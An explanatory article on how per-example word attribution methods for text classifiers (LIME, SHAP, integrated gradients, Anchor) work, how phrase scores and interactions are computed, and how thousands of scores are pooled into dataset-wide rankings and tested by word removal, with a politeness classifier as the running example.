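# Pooling per-example explanations to find what a text classifier has learned, and testing the result against theory

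## What is a per-example explanation, and why combine many of them?

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or polite or impolite. Most classifiers learn the task from labelled examples, and most give a probability for each class. A trained classifier stores what it has learned in thousands to billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why it put a particular text in a particular class. A per-example explanation is an account of one such decision, usually a list of the words in the text, each with an attribution score that measures how much the word pushed the classifier towards or away from a class. Pooling combines the scores from many texts into a summary of a whole dataset or part of it. Researchers use these summaries to describe what a classifier has learned, and sometimes to compare it with predictions from linguistics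 or psychology.

Politeness is a convenient example. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected requests that users had written to each other on Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and paid crowd workers to rate over 10,000 of them. Five people rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had sent it by email. The researchers adjusted the ratings to a common scale, averaged the five for each request, and labeled the top quarter polite and the bottom quarter impolite. They left out the middle, where raters seldom all agreed. Their classifier used word counts and markers drawn from politeness theory, such as thanks, apologies and hedges. It classified 83.8% of the Wikipedia requests correctly, compared with 86.7% for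 new human raters.

Suppose such a classifier gives the request "Could you please say more about this source?" a 0.90 probability of being polite. The probability falls to 0.60 without "please", to 0.50 without "could", and to 0.40 without either. (These numbers are invented.) How much credit should each of the two words get?

### Five ways to score a word

Deletion, or occlusion, is the simplest method. Take the word out and see how far the probability drops:

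score(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

Here f(x) is the classifier's probability for the class, given text x. "Could" scores 0.40 and "please" 0.30. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied a variant to classifiers of film reviews. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some words got negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "skip", in a review that urged readers to skip work to see the film.

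Deletion scores can mislead when one word's effect depends on another. In the politeness example, the two scores add up to 0.70, but removing both words lowers the classifier's output by only 0.50, because deletion counts their joint effect twice. If either of two words would be enough for the classification, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero and deletion misses their effect.

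LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes words in many combinations. The program makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model g, with one coefficient per word, to the results. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z runs over the copies and the weight π(z) shrinks the further a copy is from the original. The coefficients are the scores, and the user caps how many words may have one. On the four versions of the politeness request, equal weights would give "could" 0.30 and "please" 0.20 (with a constant term in the model). As the weight of the version without either word goes to zero, the scores move back to deletion's 0.40 and 0.30. So the weighting matters, and LIME's designers chose it by rule of thumb.

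SHAP takes its rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features of an input, here the words, as players who jointly produce the output, and gave each its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join:

φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with w) − v(S) ]

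The sum runs over every subset S of the other words, n is the number of words in the text, and v(S) is the classifier's output when the text contains only the words in S. Adding "could" first raises the output by 0.20, and adding it after "please" raises it by 0.40, so its score is the average, 0.30. "Please" raises the output by 0.10 when added first and 0.30 when added second, so it scores 0.20. The scores now add up to 0.50, the difference between the output with neither word (0.40) and with both (0.90). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature that contributes at least as much in one model as in another never scores lower in the first. They also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The number of subsets doubles with every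 added word, so in practice the software samples them.

All of this involves running the classifier on damaged text. In an example from *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad". *LIME-LLM* points out that a classifier trained on natural sentences may behave unreliably on such fragments, so it uses a large language model to fill the gaps with fluent alternatives.

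Integrated gradients leaves the words in place but needs access to the inside of the classifier. A neural network first turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as one of those numbers changes. The gradient at the text itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat: on the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input made all the difference. Their method therefore adds up gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline x′, for text usually all zeros, to the actual input x:

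IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A word's score is the sum of the numbers that belong to it, and the scores for the whole text add up to f(x) − f(x′). A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

Anchor turns the procedure around. Instead of removing a word, it keeps the word and changes the rest. For a set of words A, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define

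precision(A) = P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z contains A ]

where f now stands for the predicted class and z for a copy in which the program has swapped other words for similar ones of the same part of speech. If the precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 in their experiments, A is an anchor. In one of their examples, "not" and "bad" together all but guarantee a verdict of positive sentiment. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, apply the same measure to single words. It answers a different question from the other four, namely whether the word is enough to hold the decision in place. If nearly every altered copy of a text still comes out as polite, then every word in it has high precision, including words that do no work at all.

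Each method represents a missing word with a gap, a row of zeros or another word, and its scores depend on that choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the additive methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They want studies to report those assumptions alongside the scores.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the classifier's decision. It is plausible if it looks reasonable to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that papers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for what actually drove the prediction.

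They also argue that human judgment cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell what drove the decision would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions when given explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the classifier when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

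By that standard, many evaluations described as tests of faithfulness actually measure plausibility. Mihaila and colleagues describe their fluent version of LIME as more faithful, but they tested it by comparing its scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important, on 150 texts that the classifier had classified correctly. If a classifier relies on something no annotator would mark, a faithful explanation should do badly on that test.

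Better evidence comes from classifiers simple enough that we know which features they use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained some that used at most ten features for any one text, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. That is reassuring about simple classifiers, but for a large neural network we have no known set of features to check an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable for such networks, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which classifiers and on which kinds of text.

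### From one text to many

Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only one text. In the Wikipedia data, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence averaged 0.49 on the politeness scale, where zero is the average request. Requests that began with "please" averaged −0.30, presumably because a command usually follows ("Please do not remove warnings"). A classifier that had learned this pattern would correctly give "please" a positive score in "Could you please say more", but a reader would be wrong to apply that score to "please" in general. A list of scores doesn't show which texts it holds for, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues call unclear coverage.

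Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this point in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the functions that a classifier might be, given what the user already knows about it, and keep those that match its prediction on one input. The explanation of that prediction is informative if keeping only the functions that also match the explanation narrows down how the classifier could behave on other inputs. They proved that SHAP and Anchor explanations are not informative for decision trees with no limit on depth, and that gradients are not informative for differentiable functions in general. These explanations become informative once the user knows that the classifier is simple, for instance that the tree is shallow or the function has small gradients and curvature.

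The proofs concern tables of numbers, so they apply to text only by analogy. But they extend to any finite number of explanations, which matters for pooling. A pooled summary describes the texts that went into it. Extending it to new texts requires either assuming that the classifier treats similar texts similarly or testing whether the summary still holds.

People often pool explanations to find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the data at hand but are not part of what the label is meant to capture. In a classic case, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. One explanation pointed to "Posting", a word from the message headers. This was only a suspicion until they checked the whole training set, where the word occurred in 22% of the messages, 99% of them in the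 atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. After people removed many such words and the classifier was retrained, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroups but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

Pooling is also useful for audits, which check how a classifier treats people before or after it goes into use. Mor and colleagues pooled Anchor results for a classifier that detects spam in Amazon reviews of toys and games, and found that "Christmas" was among the ten words that pushed it most strongly towards "spam". The word could therefore count against an honest customer who mentions a Christmas present. A single flagged review would probably not have revealed this.

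The most ambitious use is to learn about language. A classifier trained on thousands of requests might pick up signs of politeness that no linguist had listed. The contrast between the two positions of "please" is a finding of this kind, since existing theories had not accounted for it. But Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found it by averaging the human ratings directly, without explaining any classifier.

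### Classifier, data and world

Readers can take a ranked list of words to show three things at once: what the classifier uses, what predicts the label in the data, and what is true of people or language. These can differ. For example, the classifier used the word "Posting", which predicted the label very well in the newsgroup data but reveals nothing about atheists.

A classifier can also learn patterns that don't hold in new data. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on twenty random features to predict a random target. The model fit chance patterns in its small training set, and SHAP gave substantial scores to the features it used. Shuffling those features in new data did not make the model's predictions worse. The SHAP scores therefore described the model correctly but were useless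 for finding what predicts the target.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, produced the reverse case. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. They then compared two versions of SHAP, which fill in absent features differently. The first draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The second draws values that fit the known ones, and it gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues recommend the first version for a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know about the bank's model, and the second for a biologist searching for genes, who cares little about any particular model. In text, where "could" and "please" often appear together,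 the same choice determines whether a word gets credit for appearing alongside words the model uses.

According to *Feature salience* (2026), many users believe that a feature with a high score must be informative about the label. The paper traces part of this belief's appeal to a well-known case in which an explanation of an image classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was specific to one class, but establishing that required a separate look at the data.

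Whether a pattern in the data also holds in the world depends on where the labels came from. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from learning about the phenomenon behind it, and observe that scientists who analyse a model often imply that their findings also hold for the phenomenon. In the politeness data, "polite" means that five US residents, picturing an email from a co-worker, gave a request a high rating on average. A cue that predicts those ratings may reflect politeness in English, American office manners, or the habits of Wikipedia editors, and a match with politeness theory would not by itself show which. The habits of the site clearly matter, since the classifier trained on Wikipedia was right on 67.5% of Stack Exchange requests, compared with 78.2% for one trained on Stack Exchange.

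## How is a phrase given a score, and not only a word?

Many cues are combinations of words. "Not bad" is mild praise, "no problems" is good news in a product review, and "could you" turns a command into a request, but none of these words has that effect alone. When a classifier has learned such a combination, an explanation that scores single words splits the credit among them, which is often misleading.

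*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words attribute the positive classification to "never" and "fails". After enough explanations like this, "fails" ends up on the pooled list of words that signal a good review. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows the same failure in a negative review, where the decisive phrase was "very little positive". Several methods tended to pick out "positive" or a word near it rather than the whole phrase.

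### Adding up word scores

An obvious remedy is to add up the scores of the words in a phrase. But the sum can differ from the score that the phrase would get as a unit. Suppose a classifier of hotel reviews gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The room was not bad | 0.70 |
| The room was bad | 0.10 |
| The room was not | 0.40 |
| The room was | 0.50 |

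Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.60 and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.30. These scores add up to 0.90, but deleting the whole phrase lowers the probability by only 0.20. With the rest of the sentence fixed, the Shapley values are 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", which add up to the 0.20 for the whole phrase. But these values make "not" look like a positive word and "bad" look almost irrelevant, when each word lowers the probability if it appears without the other.

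Shapley values don't always add up to the phrase's score either. Suppose a politeness classifier responds only to the full sequence "could you please", which raises the probability by 0.60. Each of the three words gets 0.20, so "could" and "you" add up to 0.40. If "could you" is treated as a single player, it splits the credit equally with "please", and each gets 0.30.

What a combination adds beyond its parts is a separate quantity, the interaction:

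interaction(A, B) = f(both) − f(only A) − f(only B) + f(neither)

For "not bad" this is 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.70. If the effects of the two words had simply added up, the sentence would have had a probability of zero. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general formula for a set of words S, in the presence of a set T of other words:

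Δ(S, T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T with L)

The sum runs over every subset L of S, and the final score is a weighted sum over the possible sets T. Anyone who pools phrases into a table needs to label the scores as unit scores or interaction scores, since "not bad" scores 0.20 as a unit and 0.70 as an interaction.

How much the interactions between words matter depends on the phrase. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions between pairs of words in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, as the models predicted other words. In BERT, words within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" interacted more than the average pair. In GPT-2, this held only at longer distances. Adding up word scores sometimes works well enough. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compared the two approaches on whole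 worked examples inside a prompt and found minimal differences, with one exception.

### Hierarchical attribution

Hierarchical attribution scores every level of a text, from single words through short phrases to the whole sentence. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) defines it explicitly. A phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores, and it should not depend on the words around the phrase. The second requirement is needed to measure interactions, because finding what combining two phrases adds requires a score for each phrase on its own.

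The simpler of their two algorithms, Sampling and Occlusion, works as follows:

1. Train a language model on the classifier's training texts.
2. Blank out the words next to the phrase (ten words in the main experiments) and have the language model fill the gap with likely alternatives. Do this 20 times.
3. Run the classifier on each of the 20 versions, once with the phrase and once with blank padding in its place.
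4. Average the differences.

As a formula, with K versions x₁ to x_K and s for the classifier's raw output before it becomes a probability:

score(p) = (1/K) Σ [ s(xₖ) − s(xₖ without p) ]

When the program scores "bad" in "The room was not bad", the word appears in many contexts, most of them without "not", so it should get a negative score. The phrase "not bad" can still get a positive score, because it stays intact while the words around it vary. The program repeats this for each phrase in a parse tree, or builds a tree itself by merging neighbouring phrases from the bottom up.

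Jin and colleagues tested the scores on film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of every phrase. For a BERT classifier, their scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for plain deletion and 0.60 for a gradient-based version of SHAP. For an older type of network, the gap between their scores and deletion was smaller (0.56 against 0.49). These figures measure plausibility, because they compare the scores with human judgment.

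The method suits pooling because each score is already an average over contexts. Jin and colleagues classify it as a form of global explanation. But the score doesn't exactly describe the phrase's effect in a particular text, and it depends on the probabilities the language model assigns to different contexts.

Later work finds the phrases differently. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction is weakest. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) also groups words that are not next to each other, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length.

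The most recent methods search directly for sets of words that interact. Earlier methods could handle about 20 inputs. Kang and colleagues reached about 1,000 by using the fact that only a few interactions matter in any one text, but their method still needed some 20,000 runs of the model for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs about tenfold. It masks random subsets of words, records the classifier's outputs, fits a set of decision trees that predict the output from the words present, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions usually contain smaller ones. In the paper's samples, when an interaction was important, more than 80% of its subsets with one word fewer were important too.

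Thies and colleagues achieved even lower errors across 54 datasets by reading the trees more efficiently and then correcting for the difference between the trees and the real model. They warn that the correction can make estimates worse for sets of three or more words, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, which most reviews exceed. SPEX and ProxySPEX mask words only within the given text and don't sample new contexts, so any averaging over contexts has to happen during pooling.

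### Classifiers that score their own phrases

All these methods explain a finished classifier from the outside. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SelfExplain*, instead built phrase scores into the classifier. A parser first divides the sentence into nested phrases. A pretrained language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the average over a phrase's words represents the phrase. An extra layer then compares each phrase with the whole text and produces a second set of class probabilities, meant to show what the classifier would predict without that phrase. The phrase's score is

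score(p) = P(predicted class, whole text) − P(predicted class, without p)

Another layer retrieves the phrases from the training data that are most similar to the whole text, usually five or ten. For a restaurant review that mentions "the good soup", these might be "great food" and "excellent taste". Both layers are also trained to predict the correct label.

Accuracy on film reviews rose with the additions, from 93.4% to 94.6% for one language model and from 94.8% to 95.1% for another. Fourteen computer science students found the explanations more adequate and easier to understand than those of two older methods, which is again evidence of plausibility.

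It is less clear whether the scores are faithful. The final prediction comes from a separate layer with its own weights, and the phrase scores do not feed into it. When Rajagopal and colleagues removed the top phrases from 50 texts, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 14%, so those phrases did affect its predictions. In another test, they trained a new classifier on the explanations alone. It reached 84% accuracy with the top phrases from the text and 93% with the retrieved training phrases, compared with 90% for the full text. The 93% is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because SelfExplain picks the retrieved phrases after processing the whole text, so they can reflect the prediction without having caused it.

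Scoring phrases did not always fix the problem with scoring single words. For a review that "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", the top-scoring units were "comprehensible" and "the lack of". Pooling would put "comprehensible" among the negative cues. The scores could also be unstable. When "a very charming and often affecting journey" became "a charming and often affecting journey of people", the top phrase changed from "often affecting" to "of people".

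Newer self-explaining classifiers rely less on parsers. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) continues a line of work that began in 2016 with two networks, one that selected words and one that classified the text from those words alone. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) replaces phrases with concepts learned from the classifier's internal activity. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a large language model follows a general set of rules in plain language and gives a written reason for each decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to language models that trace their outputs to the input, to concepts and to training data. Written reasons are easy to read, but Kang and colleagues point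 out that a language model's account of its own decision has the same limitations as its other output.

### What counts as one phrase?

Before pooling explanations, a researcher has to decide what the units are. The simplest choice is the n-gram, a fixed sequence of, say, two or three words. "Could you" is then the same unit wherever it occurs, so it is easy to count. But fragments such as "about this" also count as units, and they fill up the list.

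Parsed phrases are easier to interpret, but they can leave out important cues. A parser will find "no problems" because it is a noun phrase, but "could you" is not a phrase in a standard parse tree. In "Could you please say more about this source?", the smallest branch that contains both words is the whole question, so SelfExplain could not score "could you" separately. Parsed phrases also nest, so one word can count several times in the pooled totals. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) avoids this by using a simpler parser that cuts sentences into non-overlapping spans. The parser grouped an average of 24.4 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) into 15.3 spans, so most spans were very short. Explanation methods agreed more about these spans than about tokens. Kamp and colleagues nevertheless doubt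 that adding up token scores within a phrase makes sense, because one method may consistently score nouns higher and another the adjectives in front of them.

A third option is to let the classifier's behaviour determine the phrase boundaries, as the splitting method from 2020 does. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) likewise builds a tree from the interactions it measures, without using grammar. The resulting units are more informative about the classifier, but their counts are hard to compare because "could you" may be a unit in one text and part of "could you please" in the next.

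The best unit to score depends on the method. In tests on conversations with AI agents, *Tokengeist* (2026) found that scores based on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different words) worked better for sentences than for words, probably because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation. Another method worked better for words.

Scoring even a single word requires a decision, because most current classifiers split rarer words into pieces. *More Than Words* (2021), which gives the example of "ailments" split into "ai", "lm" and "ents", averages the scores of the pieces. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them up, which preserves the total. If each piece of "ailments" scored 0.10, the word would get 0.10 by the first rule and 0.30 by the second, enough to move it a long way up a ranking. Singhvi and colleagues found that in BERT, pieces of the same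 word interact less than other pairs, so adding up their scores is probably safer than adding up the scores of the words in an idiom. Negative prefixes may be an exception. In *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024), they had high scores of their own and turned the sentiment of the rest of the word negative, a pattern that disappears once the pieces are merged. In practice, the decision is often left to the software's default. Interpreto, a program library from Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), scores whole words unless the user chooses otherwise, and none of the four other libraries in their comparison offered that choice.

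Researchers also have to decide which variants count as the same phrase. Treating "could you", "Could you" and "can you" as one unit gives more examples to average, but it can also erase real differences. For example, converting everything to lower case removes the simplest clue to whether "please" comes at the start of a request or in the middle. *Label Forensics* (2025) goes much further and has a language model find a common description for differently worded sentences, such as "joy" for "I can't stop smiling" and "What a wonderful day". A second model checks what share of the sentences imply the description. The resulting summaries are readable but lose the wording, which a linguist might care about most.

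Phrases are merged because longer ones recur less often. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that, in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, 6% of two-word sequences and 31% of three-word sequences in the comparison text had never occurred in the training portion. Datasets for politeness or deception are far smaller, so many three-word phrases will have only one or two examples, too few for a meaningful average. Jin and colleagues had the same problem when they used real contexts from the corpus instead of sampled ones. Many long phrases had no earlier occurrence, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.66 to 0.47.

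### Readers combine words too

People who look at highlighted words may combine them into phrases themselves. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers 150 Wikipedia sentences, with each word coloured by its supposed importance to a fact-checking model. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one random word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were random in one experiment, with 64 raters, and showed SHAP scores in another, with 36. The analysis controlled for the word's own colour, its length and other features.

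Neighbouring words affected a word's rating in both experiments. With random colours, a strongly coloured word on the left raised the rating of the next word if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York", and the next word's own colour was neither very weak nor very strong. Neighbours that did not form a phrase with the word made it seem less important by contrast. With SHAP scores, the clearest effect came from the right-hand neighbour within a phrase, which raised or lowered the word's rating depending on the word's own score. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this happens because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related.

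The word's own colour mattered far more than its neighbours' colours, and the bias changed direction between the experiments, so it is hard to predict in a new setting. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that the effect exists, and question whether explanations should be shown word by word. If "New York" were scored as a unit, readers would at least not have to guess how its two colours combine.

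## How are thousands of scores combined into one ranking?

Explaining every text in a dataset produces a table of scores, with a row for each text and a column for each word or phrase. Most cells are empty because each text contains only a small fraction of the words. To rank the words, a researcher has to reduce each column to a single number, and different formulas can put very different words at the top.

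Suppose a politeness classifier has sorted a set of requests, and three words have these scores (the numbers are invented, and no word occurs twice in the same request):

| Word | Requests that contain it | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| the | 900, half classified as polite and half as impolite | 0.01 |
| please | 100, all classified as polite | 0.08 |
| kudos | 1, classified as polite | 0.40 |

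The absolute score is the score without its sign. "The" has little effect in any one request, but it is very common. "Kudos" had a large effect in one request. A linguist would probably want "please" ranked first, since it has a clear effect in many requests.

### Three formulas

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the first formula together with LIME:

root-sum(w) = √( Σ |s(w, i)| )

Here s(w, i) is the score of word w in text i, and the sum runs over all the texts. The scores of "the" add up to 900 × 0.01 = 9, and the square root is 3.0. "Please" gets √8 = 2.83 and "kudos" gets √0.40 = 0.63, so "the" ranks first.

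The formula was originally part of a method for choosing a few explanations for a person to read. The method scores a set of texts by adding up the root-sums of all the words that appear in at least one of the explanations, counting each word once. It builds the set by repeatedly adding the text that raises the total most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. Because of the square root, two words with sums of 4 each add more to the total (2 + 2 = 4) than one word with a sum of 9 (which adds 3). In simulations, this selection helped users pick the better of two classifiers, especially when they saw only a few explanations. But Ribeiro and colleagues did not test the importance formula separately.

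Taking the square root of each sum does not affect the ranking, because a larger sum always has a larger root. Taking the root earlier in the calculation can change the order. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026), for example, takes the square root of a word's importance within each patient's records before averaging over patients.

People usually average the absolute SHAP scores over all rows, as Kim, Choi and colleagues note in *φ-Table* (2025). This works well for a table of patients in which everyone has an age and a blood pressure. In text, an absent word scores zero, so averaging over all the texts divides every word's sum by the same number. This gives the same ranking as the root-sum, with "the" still first.

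Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, identify two assumptions behind the root-sum. One is that a higher score means a larger effect, even when the scores come from different texts. This is doubtful, because the size of a score depends on how many words share the credit and on the probability that the explanation has to account for. The other is that words that occur more often have a larger effect. Van der Linden and colleagues kept the first assumption and looked for ways to avoid the second. (Rescaling each explanation before pooling would address the first, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this for tabular data.)

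Their simplest alternative is the average:

average(w) = Σ |s(w, i)| / (number of texts in which w has a score other than zero)

This puts "kudos" first with 0.40, ahead of "please" with 0.08 and "the" with 0.01. The average assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A single unusual text can therefore put a word at the top, while a word that matters a lot for one class ranks lower if it also occurs in texts of other classes, where it has little effect. The choice of denominator also affects the average. Because LIME caps the number of words it scores, it might score "the" in only one text out of 900, and the average for "the" would then come from that text alone.

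The third formula discounts words whose importance is spread over several classes. It has four steps:

1. For each class c, compute the word's root-sum over the texts that the classifier put in that class.
2. Divide each result by their total, which gives the word's share for each class, p(c).
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H(w) = −Σ p(c) log p(c). This is zero if one class has everything and highest if all classes have equal shares.
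4. Turn the entropy into a weight between 0 and 1, and multiply the overall root-sum by it:

homogeneity-weighted(w) = [ 1 − (H(w) − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) ] × root-sum(w)

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word in the dataset. "The" is split evenly between the two classes, so it has the highest possible entropy and a weight of zero. "Please" and "kudos" each belong to one class, so they keep their full root-sums. Every word that occurs only once also has zero entropy and gets full weight, so the last step still needs the root-sum.

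| Word | Root-sum | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | **3.00** | 0.01 | 0 |
| please | 2.83 | 0.08 | **2.83** |
| kudos | 0.63 | **0.40** | 0.63 |

The third formula works less well when one class is much larger than the other. If 810 of the 900 requests with "the" were in the polite class, its shares would be 0.75 and 0.25, its weight would rise from 0 to 0.19, and it would score 0.57, almost as much as "kudos". A neutral word would then look like a weak cue for politeness. One remedy is to balance the texts before pooling. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues pooled explanations for a classifier of cancer pathology reports in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), using at most 1,000 reports for each combination of true and predicted class.

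All three formulas ignore the signs of the scores. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) compares this with averaging the signed scores and then taking the absolute value, which lets positive and negative scores cancel.

### Testing a ranking by removing words

If a ranking is right, deleting its top words should quickly lower the classifier's probability for the class it had predicted. Researchers first used this test for explanations of single images. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes it, a program alters the parts of an image in order of their supposed relevance and measures how fast the classifier's score falls. This measure is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

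Van der Linden and colleagues adapted the test to pooled rankings. From each text, they removed words in the order of the ranking for the whole dataset, ignoring the text's own explanation:

AOPC(K) = 1/(K + 1) × average over texts of Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked words) ]

The sum runs from k = 0 to K, and f is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. A ranking scores higher when it puts the influential words early. Suppose the classifier gives the earlier request, "Could you please say more about this source?", a 0.90 probability of being polite, which falls to 0.60 without "please", 0.50 without "could" and 0.40 without either. With K = 2, a ranking that puts "could" first and "please" second scores (0 + 0.40 + 0.50)/3 = 0.30. If removing "about" doesn't change the probability, a ranking that starts with "about" and then "please" scores (0 + 0 +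 0.30)/3 = 0.10.

Van der Linden and colleagues used two classifiers. One was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word. It labelled sentences as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.85, using a dataset of 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. The other was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. It sorted newsgroup posts into 20 subjects with an accuracy of about 0.75, using a dataset of about 20,000 posts. They pooled LIME explanations of texts that the classifiers had not been trained on, then removed up to 20 words per sentence and up to 50 per post. For comparison, they also removed words at random in five runs.

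Removing words in root-sum order did only slightly better than removing them at random on both tasks. The first words removed had no more effect than random ones, so the ranking failed at the top, which is the part a list of top cues depends on. The other two formulas did clearly better, and the probability fell steeply from the start. The average was slightly ahead on the two-class task, while homogeneity weighting led by a larger margin on the twenty-class task.

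Van der Linden and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this difference. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so each LIME score describes a word's effect on both. With twenty classes, a LIME explanation covers only the predicted class. A word like "puck" might get high scores in posts about hockey and scores near zero elsewhere. Averaging mixes these high and low scores, while homogeneity weighting favours words whose importance is concentrated in one class.

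They also plotted the top ten words for each of eight newsgroups. The root-sum mixed subject words with common words and punctuation. The average left out the common words and punctuation, but its words formed distinct groups for only a minority of the subjects. Homogeneity weighting produced distinct groups for most of them. These plots are evidence that the lists are plausible. The removal test comes closer to measuring whether they are faithful, although deleting words creates unnatural texts.

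The test is suitable for comparing formulas on the same classifier, but not for comparing classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found that the highest and lowest possible results depend heavily on a model's inner workings, so a result of 0.30 could be close to the maximum for one classifier and poor for another. The paper proposes rescaling the results to correct for this, but that takes considerable computation.

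In another version of the test, researchers retrain the classifier after removing the top features. *AGOP-IxG* used this version to compare explanation methods on two tabular datasets, and all the results were within 0.01 of each other, probably because the retrained model can switch to features correlated with the missing ones. A politeness classifier retrained without "please", for example, could rely more on "could you", so its accuracy would be weak evidence of how much the original classifier had relied on "please".

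### Separating real anchors from noise

Anchor labels each word in a text as an anchor or not, instead of giving it a graded score. For each class, Mor and colleagues therefore count how often a word is an anchor, A⁺(w), and how often it occurs without being one, A⁻(w). The root-sum becomes √A⁺(w), and the average becomes A⁺(w) / (A⁺(w) + A⁻(w)).

Words are sometimes labeled anchors by mistake, and this is more likely for common words because they appear in many examples. Homogeneity weighting does little to correct this. Mor and colleagues found that words were usually anchors in at most one class, so most already had low entropy.

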